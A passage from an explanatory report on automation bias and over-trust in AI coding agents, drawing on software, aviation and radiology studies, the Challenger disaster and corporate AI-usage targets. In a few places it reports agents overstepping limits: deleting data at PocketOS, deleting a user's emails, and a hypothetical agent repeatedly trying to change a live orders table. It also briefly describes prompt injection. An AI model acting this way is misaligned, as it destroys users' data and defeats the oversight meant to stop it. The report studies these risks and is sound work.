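Suppose the engineer at the online shop asks an agent for a function that calculates refunds on discounted items. When a customer has two discounts, the shop's checkout applies the second to the price left after the first. The agent returns this Python code, with all amounts in cents:

```python
def refund_due(price, discounts):
    """Return what the customer paid, in cents.

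    price: list price in cents
    discounts: percentages applied at checkout, e.g. [20]
    """
    # Combine the discounts, then take them off the price.
    total_discount = sum(discounts)
    return price * (100 - total_discount) // 100

def test_refund_after_discount():
    # A 50-euro coat at 20% off should refund 40 euros.
    assert refund_due(5000, [20]) == 4000
```

Someone skimming this function sees clear names, a description of each input, a comment that matches the code and a test with the right answer. The test passes and runs every line of the function, so a test coverage tool would report 100%. Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, mention "pattern matching" as one way programmers check generated code, and this function fits the pattern of good code.

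The mistake is in the word "combine". The function adds the percentages, while the checkout applies them one after the other. With a single discount, both methods give the same result.

| Discounts on a €50 coat | Customer paid | Function's refund |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | €40 | €40 |
| 20%, then 10% | €36 | €35 |
| 60%, then 50% | €10 | −€5 |

A targeted test starts from a case where the code might fail:

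```python
def test_two_discounts():
    # 50 euros less 20% is 40; 40 less 10% is 36.
    assert refund_due(5000, [20, 10]) == 3600
```

This test fails because the function returns 3500. The test takes a minute to write, but a reviewer will write it only if they think to ask how discounts combine, and the tidy comment makes that question seem settled. Trying a few ordinary orders might not reveal the mistake. If one order in 50 has two discounts, there is about a 55% chance that none of 30 randomly picked orders will have two.

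Errors of this general kind are common. In the Bangladesh survey, Latif and colleagues found that 70.7% of respondents had received AI code that was syntactically correct but logically wrong. A colleague could easily make the same mistake, and a reviewer could miss it just as easily. But a colleague who was unsure how discounts combine might leave a question in the pull request or a rough comment that would draw the reviewer's attention to the right line.

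### Tests from the same model

The engineer could ask the agent to write more tests, but AI-written tests can repeat the code's mistake. Here, a test for two discounts might check for the wrong result, 3500, and pass.

Suppose the model misunderstands the shop's discount rules in 100 tasks. A tester who works directly from those rules writes tests that catch 80 of the errors. If the model writes the tests instead, and repeats its misunderstanding in 70 of the tasks, its tests can catch errors only in the other 30. At the tester's rate of 80%, they catch 24. These numbers are again invented, but they show why the tests' independence from the code matters more than the number of tests.

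A different model may not be a fully independent reviewer either. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that LLMs judging whether code was correct tended to overrate code from LLMs and underrate code from people. This may be because human-written code looks less like what LLMs produce.

Having the same model check its own output still has some value, especially when someone asks it to look for a specific kind of problem. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, reports that AI assistants leave out security constraints unless someone explicitly asks for them. Only two of the 44 developers in the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues deliberately raised security in their prompts. The researchers later reopened 38 of the chats and asked Copilot to improve the code "based on security best practices". It fixed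 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified security protocol, but only 42% of the cases where the program didn't verify the server's identity. In the other task, it didn't mention several missing protections.

The engineer can get a more independent check by taking the expected answers from the shop's payment records instead of from the model. She can run the function on last month's discounted orders and compare the results with what customers paid. Almost every order with two discounts would show a mismatch, however convincing the comments are.

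## Does experience protect experts from over-trusting AI?

Skill in a subject helps people catch an AI tool's mistakes, but there is little evidence that time spent with the tool does. An "experienced" engineer could be one who has written payment code for 15 years or one who has used a coding agent every day for six months. Even highly skilled people miss many errors, especially when nothing in the output looks wrong.

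### Programmers and silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested both kinds of experience with 36 programmers aged 19 to 35. Each programmer completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code that visibly failed for the third. Programmers could hand in a task only after it passed automated checks, which the researchers had told them covered only basic functionality.

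Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). The six who rated themselves beginners in Python fixed 16.7%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. The rank correlation between skill and success was 0.34 (p = 0.041). Participants with more experience of AI agents, including those who often gave them long tasks, were not detectably better at finding the defects.

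The skill groups were small. The seven advanced programmers faced two silent defects each and fixed about 8 of the 14. If they had fixed two fewer, their rate would have been 43%, barely above the intermediate group's. No participant was over 35, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about engineers with 20 years of experience. But the trend agrees with the survey in Bangladesh, where more experienced programmers were more likely to say they read every line.

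Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect (79%). In the first round, confidence averaged 4.12 for missed defects and 4.30 for fixed ones. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so those who most needed to recheck their work had little sense that they should.

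Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but they produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35. In one task, for example, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five of the 35 cases, participants did not realise what the evidence meant.

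Subject knowledge probably helps a programmer with both steps, choosing which case to try and knowing what the answer should be. Using an agent every day doesn't necessarily teach either. The kind of defect also matters a lot. Participants fixed 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in the hardest task, so 57.1% is not a general detection rate for advanced programmers.

### After a visible failure

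When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came between the two, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). A single success may have been enough to make people less careful again.

But those 11 cases came from only six people. Participants who had not yet reached the visible failure in a round fixed about 39% of silent defects. If alertness had just worn off, the six should have returned to roughly that rate, but they fell far below it. Chance, or weaker programmers in that group, probably explains part of the gap. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

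Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They did not check more often in the second round, but more of their checks could expose the defect, and they recognised it more often. One participant said an unexpected failure made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Practice with the tasks could also explain some of the improvement. At work, engineers may never learn about the silent defects they approved, so using an agent for longer doesn't necessarily give them this feedback.

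### How habits change with time on the tool

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the agent's work in response to one message), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

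Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action before it runs and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This change could be reasonable, because the 1,053 hired testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Users who give up manual approval may therefore lose little protection if they watch the work instead.

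The same figures are also consistent with complacency. The Decoder points out that even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of turns. Many interruptions have nothing to do with mistakes. About 32% supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happen because the agent is slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns if those shares apply to them. Whether that is enough depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, which interruption rates don't measure.

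Monitoring works only if the user has time to intervene. It suits file edits, which the user can undo, better than deletions. The agent at PocketOS took only nine seconds, and Summer Yue couldn't stop her agent remotely.

The comparison doesn't establish that individual users became more trusting. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and some who had bad experiences may have stopped using the tool. Some new users may not have found the auto-approve setting yet. Loose permissions are common in any case. In August, Anthropic reported that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

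### Expertise in 400,000 sessions

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), separates knowledge of the task from familiarity with the tool. A model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated each user's expertise at the task, based on how precise the instructions were, what the user asked the agent to verify, and whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A senior engineer asking her first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner.

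Novices' sessions reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate. These comparisons control for the kind of work, its estimated value and several other factors.

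They are weaker evidence about catching errors. Verified success requires a model's judgment that the user achieved their goal, plus a sign such as passing tests, a commit or the user's confirmation. A successful session could therefore still contain a defect that nobody noticed. The evidence is also partly circular, because users are rated as more expert if they ask for checks and correct the agent.

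People in management occupations had the highest rate of verified success in sessions that produced code, slightly above software professionals. Anthropic suggests that management skills may transfer to directing an agent, and that managers may also be more likely to say when they get what they asked for. A manager who accepted faulty code and said they were happy with it could therefore raise the success rate.

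Experts also hand over more work at a time. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. At 250 words a minute, reading the output would take the expert about 13 minutes and the novice less than three. Greater skill may therefore not reduce the total number of errors missed. In the experiment with 36 programmers, beginners missed 83% of silent defects and advanced programmers 43%. If an advanced programmer accepted twice as much agent-written code with the same defect rate, she would miss about as many defects as a beginner.

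### Pilots and false alarms

Research on pilots shows that experts can know which check to make and still not make it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit's warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

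In practice, they applied a far lower standard than the one they stated, much like developers who distrust AI code but commit it unchecked. But an engine fire leaves less time to think than a pull request does, so the gap may not be the same size in programming.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots explaining their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. If engineers do the same, some will overstate how much they checked without realizing it. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect in the experiment. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but this finding came from a later analysis of the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

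Novices show a similar mismatch between trust and behaviour. Skitka's *Automation* reports an experiment in which 80 students did simple simulated flight tasks, 40 of them with a computer aid. The researchers told those 40 that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges were always right. On average, the students still followed the aid in 3.9 of the 6 cases where the gauges or map contradicted its instructions. Yet they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%.

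Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A tool can improve people's average performance while causing errors they would not have made alone.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested possible remedies on 144 students. Neither a second crew member nor an order to verify every instruction significantly reduced errors. Explaining to students how people over-rely on automation reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6, but it did not help them notice events that the aid failed to announce. Parasuraman and Manzey's review was less encouraging, concluding that training did not prevent automation bias.

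### Radiologists given wrong advice

Medicine allows a clearer comparison between levels of expertise. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions used BI-RADS, a standard scale for assessing breast images. They were all correct for the first ten mammograms, so that the radiologists could build up trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

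| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more than half the time. When the advice was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. A manager who looked only at ordinary results could therefore miss how much expertise matters when the tool is wrong.

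The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, so the study measures responses to supposed AI advice rather than to a working product. The study also can't show how many of the mammograms with wrong advice the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own.

Some experts resist false alarms from AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI falsely flagged aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such cases as unremarkable without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. Each group had only about three readers, so one unusually cautious expert could have made a large difference.

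Experts seem less able to notice what an AI misses. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool.

Readers did better with AI, however, when it flagged a healthy breast as suspicious. They correctly cleared 39% of these cases, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that one normal mammogram had three AI prompts, yet only two of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it, compared with six when they read it alone. The researchers suggest that readers may dismiss false prompts. Another possibility is that readers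 marked fewer cases as suspicious overall in the second round, which would both lower detection of missed cancers and clear more healthy cases.

### Physicians given wrong answers by an LLM

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ordinary recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

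Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% with the ordinary advice and 73.3% with the partly wrong advice. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, its first choice was right in about 62% of the altered ones. The wrong advice misled many of these physicians, but they probably still diagnosed most of the altered cases correctly. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

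Other research suggests that bad advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made participants less accurate than having no AI. Correct recommendations helped them considerably.

Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics, where the researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received the chatbot's help. They did little better than chance, which suggests that doctors were not copying its assessments wholesale. But the researchers did not deliberately give doctors wrong advice, and if the chatbot and the doctors usually agreed anyway, copying would be hard to detect.

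### Do experts' skills limit the damage?

Stein argues in *When the Machine Is Usually Right* that automation bias among experts is "dangerous but somewhat bounded" because they keep the skills needed to detect errors. A physician can usually recognise an implausible recommendation, and a pilot can compare instruments. People without such skills may not know what a good answer looks like, so they judge answers by how fluent they are.

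The evidence supports part of this view. More skilled programmers fixed more silent defects, and more experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better. But being able to recognise implausible answers doesn't help when the wrong answer is plausible. An experienced engineer checking the shop's faulty refund function would immediately notice a refund of −€5, but she could easily accept €35 when the right answer was €36.

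Omissions are even harder to notice. An expert can object to a strange security rule that an agent adds, but when the agent leaves out a necessary rule, no line in the code looks wrong. The British screening readers had the same difficulty with cancers that the AI did not mark. An expert can find omissions by deciding what the code needs before looking at the agent's version, but that takes some of the effort the agent was supposed to save.

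Experts must also use their skills, which the pilots in the false fire trials did not do. Those skills can also fade. *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (Inside Science, 2014) describes a study of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The study indicated that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the critical thinking skills they need in unexpected situations. If the same happens in programming, an engineer who stops writing refund code may become worse at checking it. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI generated everything.

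Expertise is also narrow, which matters especially for executives. A finance director may quickly spot an implausible sales forecast but be a novice at reviewing the code that produced it. Stein's limit on the damage would apply to the forecast but not to the code, even though the same experienced person approved both.

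## How do peers and past luck change what seems safe?

A tool seems safe if it has harmed nobody so far and every colleague uses it. A group can lower its standards this way without anyone deciding to be careless. There is good evidence that engineers are more likely to try an AI tool when their colleagues use it, but very little on whether colleagues affect how carefully engineers check its output.

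### Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. The O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between segments of the booster rockets, had failed. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle launched at 36°F (2°C).

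The sociologist Diane Vaughan went to the archives expecting to find misconduct, but found that NASA had a clear procedure for launch decisions and consistently followed it. Engineers couldn't monitor the O-rings in flight, so after each mission they worked out what had gone wrong and tried to fix it, for example with heat-resistant putty. The fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

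Vaughan calls what happened the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own safety rules because nothing has yet gone wrong. At NASA, the departures were mainly in how the hardware performed. O-ring damage beyond what the design allowed was at first an anomaly. Engineers analysed it, NASA accepted the risk, and that decision became a precedent. Eventually, *System Effects* explains, the damage was so frequent that the pattern became a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

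The warnings were less clear at the time than they seem in hindsight. A flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none, which convinced engineers that they understood the problem. Other damage occurred in such unusual circumstances that they thought it unlikely to happen again. NASA did stop flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct. But its schedule and budget did not allow it to fully analyze ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

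These experts followed the rules and, having completed every required step, believed they had done everything possible for safety. NASA's formal pre-launch review was open and adversarial, but the reviewers depended on the project teams' own analyses, so they approved the teams' conclusions. Newcomers who objected might give in once they learned that "this is the way we do it here".

Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. By the rule of three, that record alone could not rule out a failure rate as high as about one in eight. O-ring damage was further evidence of danger, but each safe return made it look less serious.

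### Does the AI industry repeat the pattern?

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that companies let unreliable model output trigger consequential actions, usually without harm, and then reduce human oversight because "it worked last time". In his words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". His main concern is prompt injection, where hidden instructions mislead an LLM, as in the example of the job applicant's CV. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes Rehberger's essay at length, shares his worry, and asks whether anyone will care before prompt injection causes serious economic harm that makes headlines.

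The NASA engineers Vaughan studied followed their safety protocols, although Willison summarises Vaughan's idea as organizations getting away with ignoring them. A company that requires formal approval of AI tools can also follow its procedure perfectly and still gradually become unsafe, if each approval relies mainly on the lack of incidents since the last one.

The analogy fits in several ways. OWASP and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have published clear warnings about trusting model output. A company whose agent has read outside emails for a year without an attack may simply not have attracted an attacker. Developers also face pressure to relax safeguards. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, the OpenClaw agent's maintainers say users complained about tighter restrictions, while looser ones risked security incidents.

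But software is much easier to change than a booster rocket. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway added a delay that protected all its customers. Models also improve, so a team may have good reason to check a new model's work less. NASA's engineers also believed their fixes had made the O-rings safer, so this argument needs care. They relied on safe returns from earlier flights, whereas a software team can run thousands of tests before it relaxes a safeguard.

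Many AI failures are also small and reversible. If an agent deletes a test database, the team can easily restore it and learn from the mistake. But a team can get used to small failures. Suppose the shop's agent tries to change the live orders table and a permission limit stops it. The engineers might investigate the first time, call it a known quirk the fifth time, and by the twentieth cite it as proof that their safeguards work. Yet the blocked attempts are also a warning that the agent keeps trying to change the table, and it could succeed if somebody gives it wider access.

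AI users have less information than NASA did in one respect. NASA engineers could see O-ring damage after a flight, but a silent defect or a data leak may leave no obvious trace.

Since Rehberger's essay, AI agents have caused well-publicised damage, including at PocketOS, though the incidents described earlier involved agents' own mistakes and excessive access, not prompt injection. Companies often tightened their safeguards afterwards, which is some evidence against the idea that safeguards steadily weaken. NASA also made many changes after Challenger, but budget cuts and a new run of successful missions weakened them. In 2003, falling foam, another problem NASA had long tolerated, damaged the shuttle Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke apart. Amazon always intended its extra restrictions on its shopping systems to be temporary, and it is too early to say whether the industry's new caution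 will last.

### Social proof and information cascades

Social proof means treating other people's behaviour as evidence of what is safe or correct. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment in which people working for the researchers stared up at nothing, and passers-by gathered and looked up too. In an experiment at the Chicago Board of Trade, financial professionals also copied other people's wrong choices instead of acting on their own information.

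Copying others is often reasonable, because they may know something useful. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how it can still mislead a group of entirely rational people. In an information cascade, each person does best by following those who acted earlier, whatever their own information suggests.

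Suppose engineers at the shop decide one after another whether to adopt a new coding agent. They initially think it is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each runs a private trial that is correct 70% of the time. They can see whether earlier colleagues adopted the agent, but not how their trials went. They adopt it if they think it is more likely safe than unsafe, and toss a coin if the chances seem equal.

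The first engineer's trial goes well, so she adopts the agent. The second engineer adopts it too, either because his trial also went well or because it went badly, the two results cancelled out, and he tossed a coin that came up in favor of adopting.

The third engineer's trial goes badly. Judging by that alone, there is only a 30% chance that the agent is safe. But she knows that the first trial went well and that the second probably did. She compares two possibilities:

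- If the agent is safe, the chance of two adoptions and then a bad trial is 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.3, or about 0.179. The 0.85 is the second engineer's 70% chance of a good trial plus half his 30% chance of a bad one.
- If the agent is unsafe, the chance is 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.7, or about 0.137.

The chance that the agent is safe is therefore 0.179 / (0.179 + 0.137), or about 57%. She adopts it despite her doubts.

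She would also have adopted it after a good trial, so the fourth engineer learns nothing new from her decision. Everyone after her is in the same position.

| Engineer | Adoptions seen | Own trial | Chance that the agent is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | Good | 70% |
| Second | 1 | Good | 84% |
| Third | 2 | Bad | 57% |
| Fourth | 3 | Bad | 57% |
| Hundredth | 99 | Bad | 57% |

If a new employee sees 99 colleagues using the agent, their choices contain no more information than the first two did, though the employee might think that 99 people have vouched for it. With these numbers, if the agent is unsafe, the group still has about a 25% chance of settling on adopting it, which is hardly better than the 30% error rate of one engineer relying on one trial. If 100 engineers pooled their trial results instead, the majority would be wrong less than 1 time in 10,000.

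Cascades are also fragile. If the third engineer told everyone that her trial had gone badly, a fourth engineer with a bad trial would put the chance that the agent is safe at 36% and reject it. Sharing failed trials could therefore protect a team more than sharing a list of who uses the tool.

The example leaves out a lot. A 57% chance that an agent is safe would be far too low if it could delete the orders table, and engineers who required 90% would not adopt it after one good trial. Colleagues also discuss the reasons for their choices. And someone can adopt an agent while keeping every safeguard, though a decision to turn on auto-approve could spread through the same reasoning.

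Widespread use doesn't prove a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues list other reasons people behave alike, including penalties for standing out and the practical benefits of making the same choice. Engineers may all use one agent because their company pays for it, or because it works well.

### Evidence from developers

The best direct evidence about peers comes from Microsoft. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) used company records to study which engineers first tried GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, between January and April 2026. The study compared engineers whose colleagues had recently used the tool with those whose colleagues had not, adjusting for seniority, previous coding activity and other factors.

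| Colleagues who had used the agent in the previous 14 days | Increase in the odds of trying it |
|---|---|
| More than a quarter of engineers under the same manager's manager | 216% |
| A quarter or more of the engineers with whom they regularly exchanged code reviews | 54% |
| Their direct manager | 82% |

A 216% increase means the odds are a little over three times as high, so an engineer who otherwise had a 2% chance of trying the agent in a given week would have about a 6% chance. Seniority did not make people hold back, since senior engineers one level above mid-level had odds about 22% higher than mid-level engineers.

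These associations are strong, but Murphy-Hill and colleagues caution that they can't separate influence from similarity. Engineers who work together may have similar tasks and interests, so they might have tried the agent anyway. Managers who used the agent may also have told their engineers to use it. More importantly for safeguards, the study measured whether people opened the tool, not whether they read the code it wrote.

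A randomised trial could separate the influence of peers from the similarity between them, but *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) shows how hard this is. The trial randomised which workers got access to Microsoft's Copilot, but not how many of their close colleagues had it. Even in the teams with the most access, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average, and the researchers say they may have been unable to detect team-level effects.

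Interviews give a better idea of how other people's experience affects trust. For *It would work for me too*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 developers who followed online discussions of AI code generators and had a median of ten years' programming experience. They then showed 11 other developers mock-ups of GitHub Copilot that displayed how many people had accepted, edited or rejected a suggestion. One participant imagined seeing that 578 others had encountered the same code, thinking "okay, so these guys used it", and then using it too.

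Others were sceptical. One said that a bug in their own code would still be a complete failure, whatever other people accepted. Another pointed out that a thousand people might vote for a solution and be wrong, while two or three security specialists warned of a threat in the comments.

Developers also learned caution from online communities. One said that a discussion of a security breach caused by Copilot's code would make them spend more time verifying suggestions. Others learned which programming languages a tool handled badly. Unlike in the cascade example, people shared what had happened to them as well as what they had chosen.

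The sample was small, and Cheng and colleagues recruited interviewees who already used such communities. The second group reacted to pictures of features that didn't exist, so their answers show how they expected to behave. The tools of 2022 mostly suggested code for a developer to accept or reject, and did not act by themselves.

Coding agents have since spread quickly. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted them only months after they became common. A follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), found them "already ubiquitous" in its sample of new projects. Useful tools can spread this fast without a cascade, so speed alone is weak evidence of why people trust them.

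### The spread of OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, spread rapidly despite published warnings. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. On 29 January 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks published a warning now titled *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*. By then the project had received more than 85,000 GitHub stars in about a week. By 26 August it had about 388,000, more than three quarters of them added after that warning.

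The warnings continued in June, when *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that criminals had put malware in the marketplace for OpenClaw's add-ons. Version 2.0, released in August, included a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted code) but left it off by default, according to *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), ClawBeat's summary of a report in The Register. In November, Perry (2026) was still warning companies about OpenClaw in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*.

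This doesn't show that users ignored the risk. People can star a project without running it, and a careful user might run OpenClaw on a spare computer with no access to important accounts. Some of the warnings came from people who sell security products. Not all the users were experts, either. One maintainer told GitHub that a good proportion of the first-time contributions the project accepted came from non-developers.

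Many users did think about limits. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, used an LLM to classify 73,093 Reddit posts about people's own experiences with OpenClaw. When users raised something that mattered to them, they focused disproportionately on the conditions around the agent's work, such as its cost, what it could access and when it had to ask. People who post on Reddit may be unusually engaged, and those who wrote about access did not necessarily restrict it.

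Popularity signals can also mislead. OpenClaw's maintainers treated a contributor's number of accepted pull requests as a sign of trustworthiness until people began copying others' work to raise their own counts.

None of this shows how much OpenClaw's users relied on one another's example. *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition--Affect--Conation Framework* (2026) surveyed users about risk, privacy, usefulness and distrust, but did not measure the influence of friends or colleagues. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) notes that there is very little research even on what leads programmers to adopt AI-generated code. Researchers could test peer influence directly by telling some engineers that most of their team uses auto-approve, telling others nothing, and comparing how many dangerous commands each group lets through.

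## Do managers' targets and executives' own habits weaken safeguards?

Managers probably reduce checking most when they ask for more output without allowing more time to review it. Targets for using AI tools have led some employees to pad their usage, but there is little evidence that these targets make people check less. There is even less evidence about executives' own habits. The clearest case, at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, involves sensitive documents rather than unchecked output.

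### Targets for using AI

Amazon aims to have over 80% of its developers use AI every week, according to Tilo (2026) in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*. People Matters, citing the Guardian, reports that managers can see on internal dashboards how often their team members use certain AI tools. The company is probably close to its target already, since a spokesperson quoted in Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi* said that 83% of engineers use Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, though not how often.

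An engineer can meet a target of using AI once a week by asking an agent to rename a variable, and can still read every line the agent writes. Employees may feel more pressure from what they think the usage numbers are for. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) reports that some staff had agents do unnecessary work to raise their token counts. An internal ranking called Kirorank, which scored staff on their Kiro activity, had a similar effect. Amazon shut it down and said it had never been a formal or approved tool. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who ran the meeting about Amazon's retail outages, told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

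In October 2026, Amazon published a memo to its software engineers. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, introduces it by saying that outcomes matter more than tools. According to Tilo, the memo calls measures such as token use and code changes "deeply flawed" but still appropriate to use, with care, when engineers think about their careers. It tells managers to look at the teams that use AI least and find out why. It also says that engineers who find AI unhelpful should document the reasons, and that this is not a failing. The memo doesn't say whether the measures count in formal performance reviews.

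Other managers have tied AI use to careers more directly. Fortune (2025) reported in July that employees seeking promotion in the Amazon division that includes Ring, the home security business, would have to describe how they had used AI and give examples of AI projects and their results. The rule didn't apply to the rest of Amazon.

*当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that Meta's head of human resources told employees "AI-driven impact" would be a main focus of their 2026 reviews. One employee then built a leaderboard that covered more than 85,000 colleagues and listed the 250 who used the most tokens. It closed two days after it became public. After Meta laid off nearly 8,000 people in May, 26 employees sued, alleging that the company had considered token use and AI activity in choosing whom to dismiss. Whether or not the allegation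 is true, employees who believe it have a strong reason to use AI even where it doesn't help.

### Do usage targets reduce checking?

The best evidence on the effects of a usage target comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. Many people tried the assistant for the first time, but monthly totals clustered at 200, and 31% of queries were repeated or had nothing to do with work.

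The company later revised its incentives and halved the target to 100, at different times in different branches. This let Gong and colleagues compare branches that had changed with those that hadn't yet. The change reduced the number of queries by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. Work-related use hardly changed, and sales employees sold 7% more per month. This is good evidence that employees had made most of the extra queries just to meet the higher target.

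Padding a query count does not necessarily weaken any safeguard. If someone asks the same question five times to reach a target of 200 queries, the last four answers don't need checking because nobody will use them. Someone hurrying to reach a target might also check less, but Gong and colleagues measured queries and sales, not whether employees verified the answers they used.

Padding AI use with unnecessary tasks is riskier when the tool can take actions. MeshClaw, the Amazon tool that staff used for such tasks, lets them create agents that connect to workplace software and act for them. An agent sorting files that didn't need sorting can still delete the wrong one, so the company takes on a risk for no benefit.

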